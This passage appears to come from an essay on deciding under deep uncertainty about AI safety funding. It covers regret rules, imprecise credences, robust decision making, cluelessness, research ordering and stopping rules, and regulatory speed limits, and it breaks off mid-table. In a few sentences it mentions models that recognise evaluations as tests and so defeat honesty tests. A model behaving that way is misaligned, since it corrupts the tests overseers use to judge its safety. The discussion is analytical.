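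An old objection to the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose a third project gains 40 if q is 0 and loses 40 if q is 0.4, with its value falling steadily in between. The largest regrets become 45 for investing, 40 for doing nothing and 75 for the new project. The funder now prefers doing nothing to investing, even though neither has changed and the new project has the largest regret of the three. Defenders reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so new opportunities ought to matter. That reply is coherent, but it means a funder should be careful about which far-fetched options to include.

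Expected value avoids this problem but needs an average q, which depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) calls this difficulty the problem of multiple partitions. Treating every value of q from 0 to 0.4 as equally likely gives an average of 0.2. But suppose q is 0.4 multiplied by the chances of four further steps, each of which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The range of q is still 0 to 0.4, but its average is 0.4 × 0.5^4, or 0.025. The investment is worth making if the average is 0.2, but not if it is 0.025.

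### When both choices are permissible

A person who finds any single probability arbitrary can hold a set of probabilities, called an *imprecise credence*. In our funder's set, the average q is above 0.05 under some members and below it under others. Greaves compares three rules for such cases. Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every member of the set, so the funder may invest or not. Under the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any member, so neither choice is permissible. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether investing is permissible and whether not investing is.

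The liberal rule is also known as *maximality*, and Mogensen tentatively favours it because it does not impose a preference where the evidence gives none. However, the rule can permit options that are never best. Suppose the funder could also buy a smaller version of the investment that costs 3 and returns 50 × q. Doing nothing is better than the small version when q is below 0.06, and the full version is better than the small one when q is above 0.04, so the small version is never best. Maximality still permits it because neither alternative is better at every q from 0 to 0.4. A narrower rule, which permits only options that are best according to at least one member of the set, excludes the small version.

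Two options can both be permissible without being equally good. If they were equally good, cutting the price from 5 to 4 would make investing the better choice. Here, the cut only shifts the range of results to between −4 and 36, and both choices remain permissible.

This doesn't settle whether the funder should invest, but it shows what evidence would. Under maximality, the funder must invest once the lowest defensible average q rises above 0.05, and must decline once the highest falls below it. Evidence that only moves q within the middle of the range doesn't change the result.

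### Robust decision making

The rules so far take the options and the range of q as given. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, at the American research institute RAND, developed *robust decision making* for groups that disagree about the models as well as the numbers. Water planners in the American West have used it to prepare for a changing climate. A typical analysis runs as follows:

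1. The participants list their options, their aims, the quantities they are unsure about, and one or more models that connect these.
2. They choose a candidate plan and calculate how it would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without saying how likely each is.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan does badly.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run the calculations again.
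5. They compare the surviving plans by what each costs and where each still fails, and choose which weaknesses to live with.

A small version works for our investment. Suppose the funder is also unsure of the 100, and thinks the return if everything else goes right could be as low as 20 or as high as 140. Combining four returns with five values of q gives 20 futures, with these net results:

| q | Return of 20 | Return of 60 | Return of 100 | Return of 140 |
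|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 19 | 35 | 51 |

The plan loses money in six futures. In four, nobody acts on the test's findings, and in the other two, the test is weak and q is at most 0.2. The funder might therefore pay 1 more for a binding promise from the developer to act on bad results, which keeps q at 0.1 or higher. The revised plan loses money in only three futures, all with a return of 20, but it earns 1 less in every future where q would have been at least 0.1 anyway.

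The analysis should show why a plan fails, not how many times it fails. A critic could object that counting failures still introduces probabilities, since "three in 20" sounds like a 15% chance of failure but depends on which values someone chose for the table. Probabilities can instead be considered at the end, for one condition. With a return of 100, the promise gains 9 if q would otherwise be 0 and loses 1 if q would be at least 0.1 anyway, so it is worth buying if the first possibility has more than a 10% chance. People may be able to agree on whether it does without agreeing on anything else in the table.

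The method can't test a plan against a future no one has thought to model. Its defenders recommend plans that people can revise after a surprise, which is good advice when people can survive the first one.

### Info-gap theory

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim takes a different approach, asking how wrong a best estimate could be before a plan fails. In Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory*, the funder would:

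1. make a best estimate of q, say 0.2;
2. consider wider and wider ranges around it, so that a *horizon of uncertainty* of 0.1 covers q from 0.1 to 0.3;
3. set the lowest acceptable result;
4. find, for each option, the widest horizon within which even the worst value of q gives an acceptable result, which is the option's *robustness*;
5. choose the option with the most robustness for that requirement.

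We can compare our investment with a cheaper one that costs 1 and returns 50 × q. At the best estimate, ours yields 15 and the cheaper one yields 9.

| Lowest acceptable net result | Robustness of the first investment | Robustness of the cheaper one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Between the two investments, a funder who wants only to avoid a loss should prefer the cheaper one, and a funder who needs a gain of more than 3 should prefer the first. But for a funder who wants only to avoid a loss, doing nothing is better than either, because it avoids a loss whatever q is. The decision therefore depends heavily on the minimum gain the funder requires. Someone who sets that minimum at zero will never fund a required measure, just like someone who follows maximin.

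The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's sharpest critic, argues that measuring robustness outwards from an estimate makes little sense when uncertainty is so severe that the estimate may be worthless. He also argues that the calculation is a form of maximin applied near the estimate. Our investment's robustness of 0.15 covers values of q down to 0.05, but no one has ruled out lower values.

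Ben-Haim answers that the horizon has no fixed limit and that the method doesn't assume the truth lies near the estimate. An analyst using maximin has to name the worst case, which info-gap theory doesn't require because it calculates how much error each plan can tolerate. But a funder still has to judge whether an error of 0.15 is large, and there is little evidence for judging that for q in AI safety. The method suits the parts of the plan where the estimates have some track record behind them, such as how often a company fixes the faults its testers report.

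### Dividing computing power when danger is high

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to AI safety. It models a single AI company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers. A regulator wants to lower the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, while capping how much service customers lose and delaying no stage of development by more than 12 months.

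The scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over that period, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced Plan A. Gan sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40%.

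Danger comes both from the time spent at each level of capability and from each step up to a higher one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and halving H would reduce that chance to 50%. Extra computing power has diminishing returns. Learning about safety continues at half its normal rate with no dedicated computing power, and quadrupling safety's share of computing power doubles the other half.

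### Who should pay, and when

The computing power for more safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately but causes no delay. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous stage. In the baseline, each unit taken from capability research therefore removes 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers. But slower development also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when it finishes.

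Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that released computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, which Gan calls full redeployment, their share would rise to 95% at the end. Delay would then cause a large loss, and the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers. If they could use none of it, delay would cause little loss, and some should come from capability research too. In the baseline, the dividing line between these two cases is a final customer share of 63.5%.

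That threshold changes easily with the assumptions. A regulator willing to take more than about 30% of customers' service during the period should slow capability research even under full redeployment, because each further unit taken hurts customers more. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing did not go to serving paying customers, so on those figures the extra safety research should come from slowing capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

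The value placed on customer service matters even more. The baseline assumes that this value rises with the square root of the quantity of service. If it levels off faster, rising with the fourth root, the threshold moves from 63.5% to 240%. Since no share can exceed 100%, capability research should then always contribute. Short-run data on how customers respond to prices point to this faster leveling off, so the case for placing the burden on customers is weaker than the baseline suggests.

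Timing affects the danger more than the source of the money does. In the main results, customers can lose 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Plan, with capability research kept at 50% | Safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.00% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% throughout | 57.68% |
| One change | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.14% |
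| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.01% |

Spending early on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a further 6.67 percentage points without customers giving up any more. A plan that changes course only once, 30% of the way up the scale of capability, achieves more than four fifths of that reduction. Customers give up little for early safety research because the company has less computing power and weaker models then. Early research also protects against almost all of the danger, most of which comes late. Letting the best twelve-stage plan cut capability research as well would lower the chance of catastrophe by at most another 0.91 points at this budget.

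The argument for spending early could fail if researchers learn little about strong models by studying weak ones. In Gan's model, the share going to safety relative to customers should rise over time only if the productivity of safety research grows by more than 5.5% a month. Many researchers would find such growth plausible, since the behaviour they most want to study may appear only in later models.

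### Choosing before knowing how safety research works

Suppose the regulator has to fix the shares in advance, without knowing how safety research will turn out. Gan tests 13 possibilities. For example, safety research might be less or more productive than expected, lose part of its value as models grow stronger, or have a *spillover*, meaning that it also makes models more capable. Danger might also continue after the 18 months. For each of the 11,804 combinations of constant shares, the model calculates the chance of catastrophe under every possibility. A combination's regret under a possibility is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best affordable combination for that possibility. The regulator picks the affordable combination whose largest regret is smallest.

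Under full redeployment and the 11.5% budget, the choice is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. Six of the 13 possibilities show what follows:

| How safety research turns out | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe under the fixed shares | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0 |
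| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0 |
| Spillover | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and improves with more computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| As expected, but danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

In the ten possibilities without spillover, the regret from not knowing the technology is at most 0.28 points across every budget Gan tried, and at most 0.15 at the 11.5% budget, because the best use of the money is nearly the same whether safety research is strong or weak. With spillover, the largest regret under full redeployment is 5.90 points. Safety work then speeds up development, so customers lose less than planned, and a regulator who had known this could have funded more safety research. Finding out in advance whether there is spillover would eliminate the 5.90-point regret, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

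This is encouraging for a funder who doesn't know q, because not knowing how well a measure works need not change what to buy. But low regret doesn't mean low risk. When danger continues, the fixed shares have no regret because no affordable combination does better, yet they still leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. Measuring regret in percentage points also obscures the relative gain in this case. The chance of safety rises more than thirtyfold, from about 0.02% to 0.75%, and whether that counts as a success depends on the argument about log odds and probability.

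The baseline assumes that a company that gets through the 18 months is safe from then on, which in effect sets part of q to 1. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best twelve-stage plan reduces it to 13.76%, and the answer about who should pay stays the same. If the period lasts 36 months but still carries a 75% chance at full speed, the same kind of plan reduces it to 25.38%, half the figure for 18 months. The model includes only one company, which obeys, and represents its rivals only as a deadline. The regret results cover only constant shares, so they don't show how a twelve-stage plan would do if the technology were unknown.

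### Cluelessness

Gan's regulator knows what a catastrophe is and has a list of 13 ways the world might be. Some philosophers think we know far less than this about the consequences of our actions. Trivial actions change who meets whom and which children are born, and those effects spread through all later history. Mogensen retells a priest's story that a boy rescued from drowning in the Danube was Adolf Hitler.

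Greaves argues that most effects of this kind don't cause problems for decision-making. Helping someone across the road could lead to a future dictator, but not helping could do so just as plausibly. In such cases of *simple cluelessness*, the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have specific reasons to think that one option would have better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding of health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These effects, good or bad, could matter more than the lives saved, and the arguments on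 the two sides are too different for us to assume that they cancel out.

The bednet charity can save a child's life for less than $4,500, while another charity spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good, and who uses a set of probabilities and the maximality rule, need not prefer either charity to the other. The same argument applies to safety measures, because a better test might prevent a disaster but might also reassure a company enough to release a dangerous model sooner.

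One response is to keep using a single best estimate. Greaves describes this "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive because it understates how little we know. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, takes up that dispute and attributes the discomfort to *fragile* estimates, which a little more evidence or thought could change a great deal. On that view, if an estimate of q might easily move from 0.2 to 0.02, that is a reason to look for more evidence, but the estimate is still usable in the meantime.

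Greaves also points out that many other decisions have this structure. People choosing a career or whether to have children, and governments deciding whether to go to war, have strong considerations on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. We would think it unhealthy for someone to be paralysed by every such choice, so either the worry about charity is equally excessive or something other than conflicting reasons explains it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, by contrast, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

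### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also called *Cluelessness*, bases a stronger argument on *unawareness*. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and we can picture others only too vaguely to say how good or bad they would be. The argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would give it the higher expected value.
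- If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect that reasoner to favour either action, or to rank them equally.
- Our understanding of the total consequences of every action is that coarse.

Concern for everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, therefore gives no reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni adds that this doesn't make everything pointless, because honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the whole future can still guide us.

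The most natural reply is that unknown benefits and harms cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that discovering any new consideration would break the symmetry. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that if new information shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be. The commenter is partly right, since an estimate of zero today is compatible with expecting to revise it tomorrow. But the cancelling argument works only if zero is the right estimate, and this doesn't show that it is.

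Other critics object to the refusal to rank the options. Suppose a funder has been offered our investment for 5. Maximality permits the funder to give up the offer for nothing and then pay 6 for the same investment, which leaves the funder certain to be 1 worse off than if they had accepted the offer. This is known as a *money pump*. DiGiovanni responds that the argument depends on choosing at each step without regard to earlier ones, a principle less plausible than the premises of the unawareness argument. A funder who remembers giving up the offer can refuse to pay 6. This avoids the certain loss, but it lets past choices decide between options even when those choices don't change the options' future results.

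Greaves and MacAskill deny that unawareness differs in kind from ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and still have to weigh possibilities against each other. Richard Ngo argues that the premises would also make people clueless in everyday decisions, where they are unaware of many things too but we don't call them clueless. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand the mechanisms and have a record of success, whereas attempts to improve the far future keep running into considerations that reverse earlier conclusions. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can make decisions even though impartial ethics already leaves some matters open, such as which probabilities to start with. It defends a preference for simplicity as a way to do the same under unawareness.

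The same commenter made a more practical reply, which resembles a wager. If the argument is wrong, we should do whatever looked best before. If it is right, no other option is better, so we lose nothing by doing the same thing. Another commenter objected that the argument undermines the reasons the action looked best. For anyone less than certain of the argument, the wager still seems sound when only impartial concern is at stake. It is weaker when another value favours a different use of the money. If cluelessness is true, a funder who pays for a safety test instead of helping a friend in need gives up something of definite value for no reason.

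The objection also matters less to funders whose case doesn't depend on the far future. DiGiovanni notes that someone who sets aside the consequences we are clueless about should probably favour causes with near-term benefits. Preventing a disaster that would kill people alive today is such a benefit, and Jones's estimate of its value left out future generations. A funder who counts only people alive today still doesn't know q, but can use the rules above. How far this helps depends on the measure. Requiring companies to report accidents will mostly work through institutions we understand fairly well. A plan for controlling superintelligence depends on events unlike any in our experience, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone's intuitions about those are well calibrated.

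## What to do first and when to stop

A funder who can't estimate the completion probability can sometimes learn more about it by starting work. If a plan's requirements are steps with visible results, each result changes the outlook for the remaining steps, and the funder can stop paying after a bad result. The order of the steps determines how much money the funder has spent by then.

### The ordering rule

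Suppose a plan has two independent steps, and failure at either one ends it. One costs 30 and has a 30% chance of success, and the other costs 10 and has a 90% chance. The funder spends less on average by starting with the harder step. That order costs 30, plus another 10 in the 30% of cases where the first step succeeds, for an average of 33. Starting with the cheaper step is more likely to show some early progress, but it costs 10, plus another 30 in the 90% of cases where that step succeeds, for an average of 37.

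The same comparison gives a general rule. If steps A and B have costs c_A and c_B and chances of success p_A and p_B, A should come first when

c_A + p_A × c_B < c_B + p_B × c_A

which rearranges to

c_A / (1 − p_A) < c_B / (1 − p_B)

Each side is a step's cost divided by its chance of failure, which is about 43 for the hard step and 100 for the easy one. In a plan with many steps, taking them in increasing order of this ratio minimises the expected cost, because swapping any two neighbouring steps that are out of order lowers it. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 discovered the rule independently in different contexts.

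The chance that both steps succeed is 0.27 in either order, but the order can affect whether the plan is worth starting. Success at both steps must be worth at least 33 / 0.27, or about 122, if the hard step comes first, and at least 137 if the easy step does.

For backups, where one success is enough, the funder should begin with the option that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success, c / p (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*). If the two steps were backups, the average cost would be 13 (10 + 0.1 × 30) when starting with the easy one and 37 when starting with the hard one.

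A funder may know only a range for each step's chance of success. The expected cost of a series of requirements is highest when every chance is at the top of its range, because each success leads to more spending. To keep that worst case as low as possible, the funder can apply the rule using those top values. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) covers the harder case where a plan needs only some of its parts, and gives an ordering whose worst-case expected cost is at most twice the minimum.

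### Looking for failure early

*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning projects in machine learning and mathematics, compares a 30-minute task that has a 90% chance of success with a four-hour task that has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a task, the short one should go first, because its time divided by its chance of failure is 300 minutes, compared with 400 for the long one. If failure can show at any moment, the long one should go first by a small margin, because its failure rate is about 0.38% a minute, compared with 0.35% for the short one.

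The essay's broader advice is to "de-risk" every part of a project before completing any of it, by finding a low-effort way to check whether each part is feasible. For instance, before building a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and check that they are suitable.

In the two-step plan, suppose a pilot costing 2 would reveal half of the hard step's failures. The funder would then pay for the full hard step only 65% of the time, and the average cost would fall from 33 to 24.5 (2 + 0.65 × 30 + 0.3 × 10).

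### Deadlines, parallel teams and linked steps

The ordering rule assumes that delay does no harm. Suppose each step takes a year. Two teams working in parallel could finish in one year instead of two, but the funder would always pay 40, which is 7 more than the average cost of working in sequence. If there is a 20% chance that a result in the second year would come too late, working in parallel raises the chance of finishing in time by 0.27 × 0.2, or 0.054. That is worth the extra 7 if success is worth more than about 130. A funder can also run some steps in parallel and others in sequence, and Ünlüyurt reviews methods for grouping tests into batches when each batch has a fixed cost.

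A slow step may also need to start first to meet a deadline, whatever its ratio. If a law takes three years to pass and superintelligence may arrive in four, the campaign for the law can't wait for the results of a two-year research project. Other steps have a fixed order. For example, a company can't test a monitoring system before someone has built it.

The rule can also fail when one step's result helps predict another's. Suppose three steps cost 10 each. Steps A and B each have a 50% chance of failing and always succeed or fail together, while C fails 20% of the time, independently of them. The rule gives the order A, B, C, at an average cost of 20. But once A has succeeded, only C can still end the project, so C should come second, which lowers the average to 19. Two honesty tests would be linked like A and B if a model could defeat both by recognising them as tests. For long lists of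 linked steps, no known method always finds the best order quickly, though Ünlüyurt reports a method whose orders never cost more than four times the minimum.

### The value of being free to stop

Suppose a first stage of research costs 10 and has a 20% chance of showing that a second stage, costing 50, will return 200. Otherwise the second stage would return nothing. A funder who commits to both stages in advance spends 60 for an average return of 40, a loss of 20. A funder who is free to stop pays for the second stage only after a good result:

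−10 + 0.2 × (200 − 50) = 20

The difference of 40 is the *option value* of the first stage, the extra value of being free to continue or stop after seeing its result. Here it equals 80% of 50, because the funder avoids wasting 50 in 80% of cases.

Being able to stop also lowers the break-even probability. The committed funder needs at least a 30% chance that the second stage will pay off, while the funder who can stop needs only 10 / 150, or about 7%.

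Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a rule for projects with many small stages, where the benefit comes only after the last. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the benefit's standard deviation, which measures how uncertain it is. They assume that the benefit follows a bell curve and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should continue if

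C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the draws that come out at μ or higher. If finishing is expected to cost 100, the rule gives these cut-offs:

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 150 | −32 |

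More uncertainty makes a project more attractive, because the funder can stop if it turns out badly. The last row applies to a technology that might turn out worse than what it replaces. Its average benefit is negative, but spending a little more could show that it is beneficial.

The table applies only if uncertainty shrinks as the work proceeds. With some alignment research, the funder might not learn whether it works until someone builds superintelligence. The funder would then have no chance to stop in time and should judge the research as the committed funder would, however uncertain its benefit.

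### Working to learn and waiting to learn

Uncertainty can be a reason to start a project or a reason to wait, and Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives an example of each. In the example that favors starting, the first phase costs $1. There is a 50% chance that the project is then complete and a 50% chance that it needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80, which is less than the expected cost of $3 if the firm commits to finishing. But a firm that starts, and stops if it needs the second phase, gains 0.5 × 2.80 − 1, or $0.40, on average. The firm gains nothing by waiting, because only starting can reveal the cost.

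In the other example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year the price will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the price falls, gains 0.5 × $1.20, or $0.60, on average. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made this case for delay a central theme of their 1994 book on investments that a firm can't undo.

AI safety researchers won't learn whether they can detect hidden goals inside a model unless they try. But they will learn whether the next government supports a treaty, and which kind of AI comes to dominate, even if nobody funds research tailored to those outcomes. That favours starting general research now and delaying work that depends on a particular AI design or government.

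A deadline weakens the argument for waiting but doesn't always reverse it. In Pindyck's second example, waiting is still better unless the opportunity has more than a two-thirds chance of disappearing by next year.

### How long to persist without success

Research often produces a long run of failures instead of one clear result. Economists study this situation with *bandit* models, named after slot machines. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models people who divide their effort between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that is either good or bad. A good risky activity produces breakthroughs at random times, at an average rate λ, while a bad one produces nothing.

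One breakthrough proves that the risky activity is good. Until one comes, the odds that it is good fall steadily. After t years of full effort, they are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λt).

A simple version for a safety funder has a single breakthrough, worth 100 after allowing for the completion probability. Research costs 10 a year, and an approach that can work produces the breakthrough at a rate of 0.5 a year. If p is the current chance that the approach can work, further effort gains 0.5 × p × 100 a year. This gain shrinks with every year of failure while the cost stays the same, so at some point the funder should stop. The two are equal when

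p = cost per year / (λ × value of the breakthrough) = 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.2

| Years without a breakthrough | Chance that the approach can work | Expected gain, per year of further work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 13 |
| 2.8 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 6 |

Once an approach's chance of success falls below 0.2, the funder has no reason to hope that a little more work will make it worth funding. Further failure would only lower the chance, and the expected gain already includes the possibility of success. Even so, one in five approaches that the funder abandons at this point could have worked.

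Higher stakes justify funding for longer, but the extra time grows slowly. If the breakthrough were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the funder should continue until the chance fell to 0.02, which takes 7.8 years instead of 2.8. Each further tenfold increase adds about 4.6 years. Raising the completion probability q has the same effect, so a funder who overestimates q tenfold will continue about five years too long.

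In the full model, a good activity can pay repeatedly, which is another reason to persist, since one success shows that more will follow. Suppose the safe activity pays 1 a year, a good risky one pays 4 a year on average, λ is 0.5 and people discount the future at 10% a year. Someone who looked only at immediate returns would stop when the chance of the risky activity being good fell below 25%. With r as the discount rate, s and g as the two returns, and m as r / λ, the best cut-off is

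m × s / ((m + 1) × (g − s) + m × s)

which is about 5%. Five teams sharing results and maximising their joint return should continue until it falls to 1.3%. Keller and colleagues found that teams acting for themselves usually stop at the 5% cut-off, because each would rather let the others pay for the last experiments.

### Hard problems and bad approaches

Repeated failure may mean that the approach is bad, or that the problem is hard and even a good approach needs more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell which. The researcher's best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones, whereas a researcher who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach.

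Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 1 a year if the problem is easy and 0.1 a year if it is hard. After three years of failure, the chance that the first approach is sound falls to 28%, and the researcher switches to a second. If that also fails for three years, the chance that the first is sound rises to 32%, because the second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which would also explain the first failure.

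This is a reason not to treat early failures in alignment as final. But the same evidence makes a quick solution by any approach less likely, so the outlook hasn't necessarily improved.

### When a test can't settle the question

The ordering and stopping rules both rely on trustworthy results, but a safety method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. The ordering rule depends on the chance that a test will *show* failure. Suppose the hard step in the original example still has a 70% chance of failing, but tests on current models would reveal only a tenth of those failures. Its ratio then rises from 43 to 30 / 0.07, or about 430, and the easy step should go first. Starting with the most doubtful part of a plan makes sense only if there is a way to find out now that it won't work.

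Unreliable results also reduce option value. In the two-stage example, suppose the first stage always recognises a method that will work on stronger models, but also gives a good result for some fraction f of the methods that won't. The expected gain falls from 20 to

20 − 40 × f

It reaches zero when half of the bad methods pass. f is likely to rise as models get better at recognising tests, as Anthropic's newer models appear to have done. A funder can respond by paying for better tests before paying for the methods those tests would judge.

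Most models of research also assume that a failed project loses only the money spent on it. Some safety experiments carry risks of their own, as did the tests that reached the open internet. If the first stage in the example had a 1% chance of causing harm worth 2,000, its expected gain of 20 would fall to zero.

Abandoning failed safety research differs from abandoning a failed drug because society may still get superintelligence. If a required step has failed, ending the research saves some money, but stopping or slowing AI development is far more valuable.

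### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should slow a technology that may be dangerous. People learn about the technology by *doing*, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens, and by *waiting*, since some evidence arrives with time. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so keeping the technology small now preserves the option of halting it later.

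For example, suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being good and will be in use for two years. At full scale, society gains 10 a year if it is good and loses 80 a year if it is bad, for an average gain of 1 a year. Deploying it fully at once therefore gains 2 on average over the two years. Deploying it at a tenth of full scale in the first year, then expanding to full scale if the results are good and staying at a tenth if they are bad, gains about 8.3. If the evidence would arrive without any deployment, waiting a year before deciding would gain 9.

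Now suppose the firm collects the full gains but bears only half the harm. It expects 10 from full deployment at once and 9.1 from starting small, so it deploys fully at once even though society would be better off if it didn't.

An *adaptive speed limit* sets the largest scale allowed at each date and changes as the regulator learns. It equals the scale the regulator would choose with its current information if it controlled the technology directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much more willing it is than the regulator to take risks, this limit gives society the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns. The firm may know more than the regulator, and if it chooses to go slower than the limit, its caution benefits society too. They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would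 never want to abandon partway through.

The result extends to cases where researchers use the time to make the technology safer. In this version, a dangerous technology can become safe, but this is less likely at larger scales. Waiting then gives people time to fix the danger as well as learn about it.

The proofs do not determine how strict the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the pause many public figures called for in 2023 was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from scaling and it has not caused significant harm. The model also assumes that harm is a continuing loss that grows with scale. A single disaster that ends all further decisions would make learning by doing less attractive, because the most informative result would arrive too late to use.

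### Learning before development resumes

A regulator may also have limited time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power. That comes to 17.2 months, out of a maximum of 30 for safety and development together.

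Gan proposes that the company put all its computing power into safety research first and then follow its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep the original pace, and can use the rest for more safety research. One version of this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers receive 13% less service over five years than they otherwise would have. The plan works even if research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. It requires research to be at most 21% more productive than the minimum any plan would need.

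Delaying the safety work could make it more productive, and the results would have less time to become outdated as models improve. But models built in the meantime would lack protection, and a later pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. As in Gan's companion paper, early work protects more of the period ahead. If its results don't carry over to stronger models, it becomes harder to keep both promises.

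A deadline also affects when to give up on a line of research. In the bandit example, suppose a breakthrough needs two more years of engineering before anyone can use it, and superintelligence arrives at a constant rate of 0.2 a year. The chance of having those two years is then 67%, which lowers the breakthrough's value from 100 to 67. The funder should therefore stop when the chance that the approach can work falls to 0.30 instead of 0.20, which happens after 1.7 years instead of 2.8.

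Gan's regulator must set its rules before learning how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that productivity. If it is below 57% of the assumed value, no plan can keep both promises. A regulator free to revise its rules, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, could find this out from the first months of research and then, before companies build the most dangerous models, decide whether to extend the delay or accept more danger. This would work only if outside assessors could measure how much the research had reduced the danger.

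## When the other requirements depend on other people

Gan's regulator could count on the company to obey. Most funders and companies cannot count on such cooperation, because many of the remaining requirements are decisions that other people make for their own reasons. The completion probability q therefore depends partly on what those people do, which can change once they see what the funder has done. For example, a company that delays a dangerous model achieves little if a rival releases a similar one, but the rival may be more willing to wait if the company has already done so.

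### The weakest-link game

In a *weakest-link game*, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. The flood comes in at the lowest stretch, so nobody gains from building higher than the neighbour who builds least.

Suppose two AI developers can avoid a disaster only if both are careful. Avoiding it adds 10 to each developer's payoff, and being careful subtracts 3 from a developer's own payoff. Each cell gives the first developer's payoff and then the second's.

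| | Second is careful | Second is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
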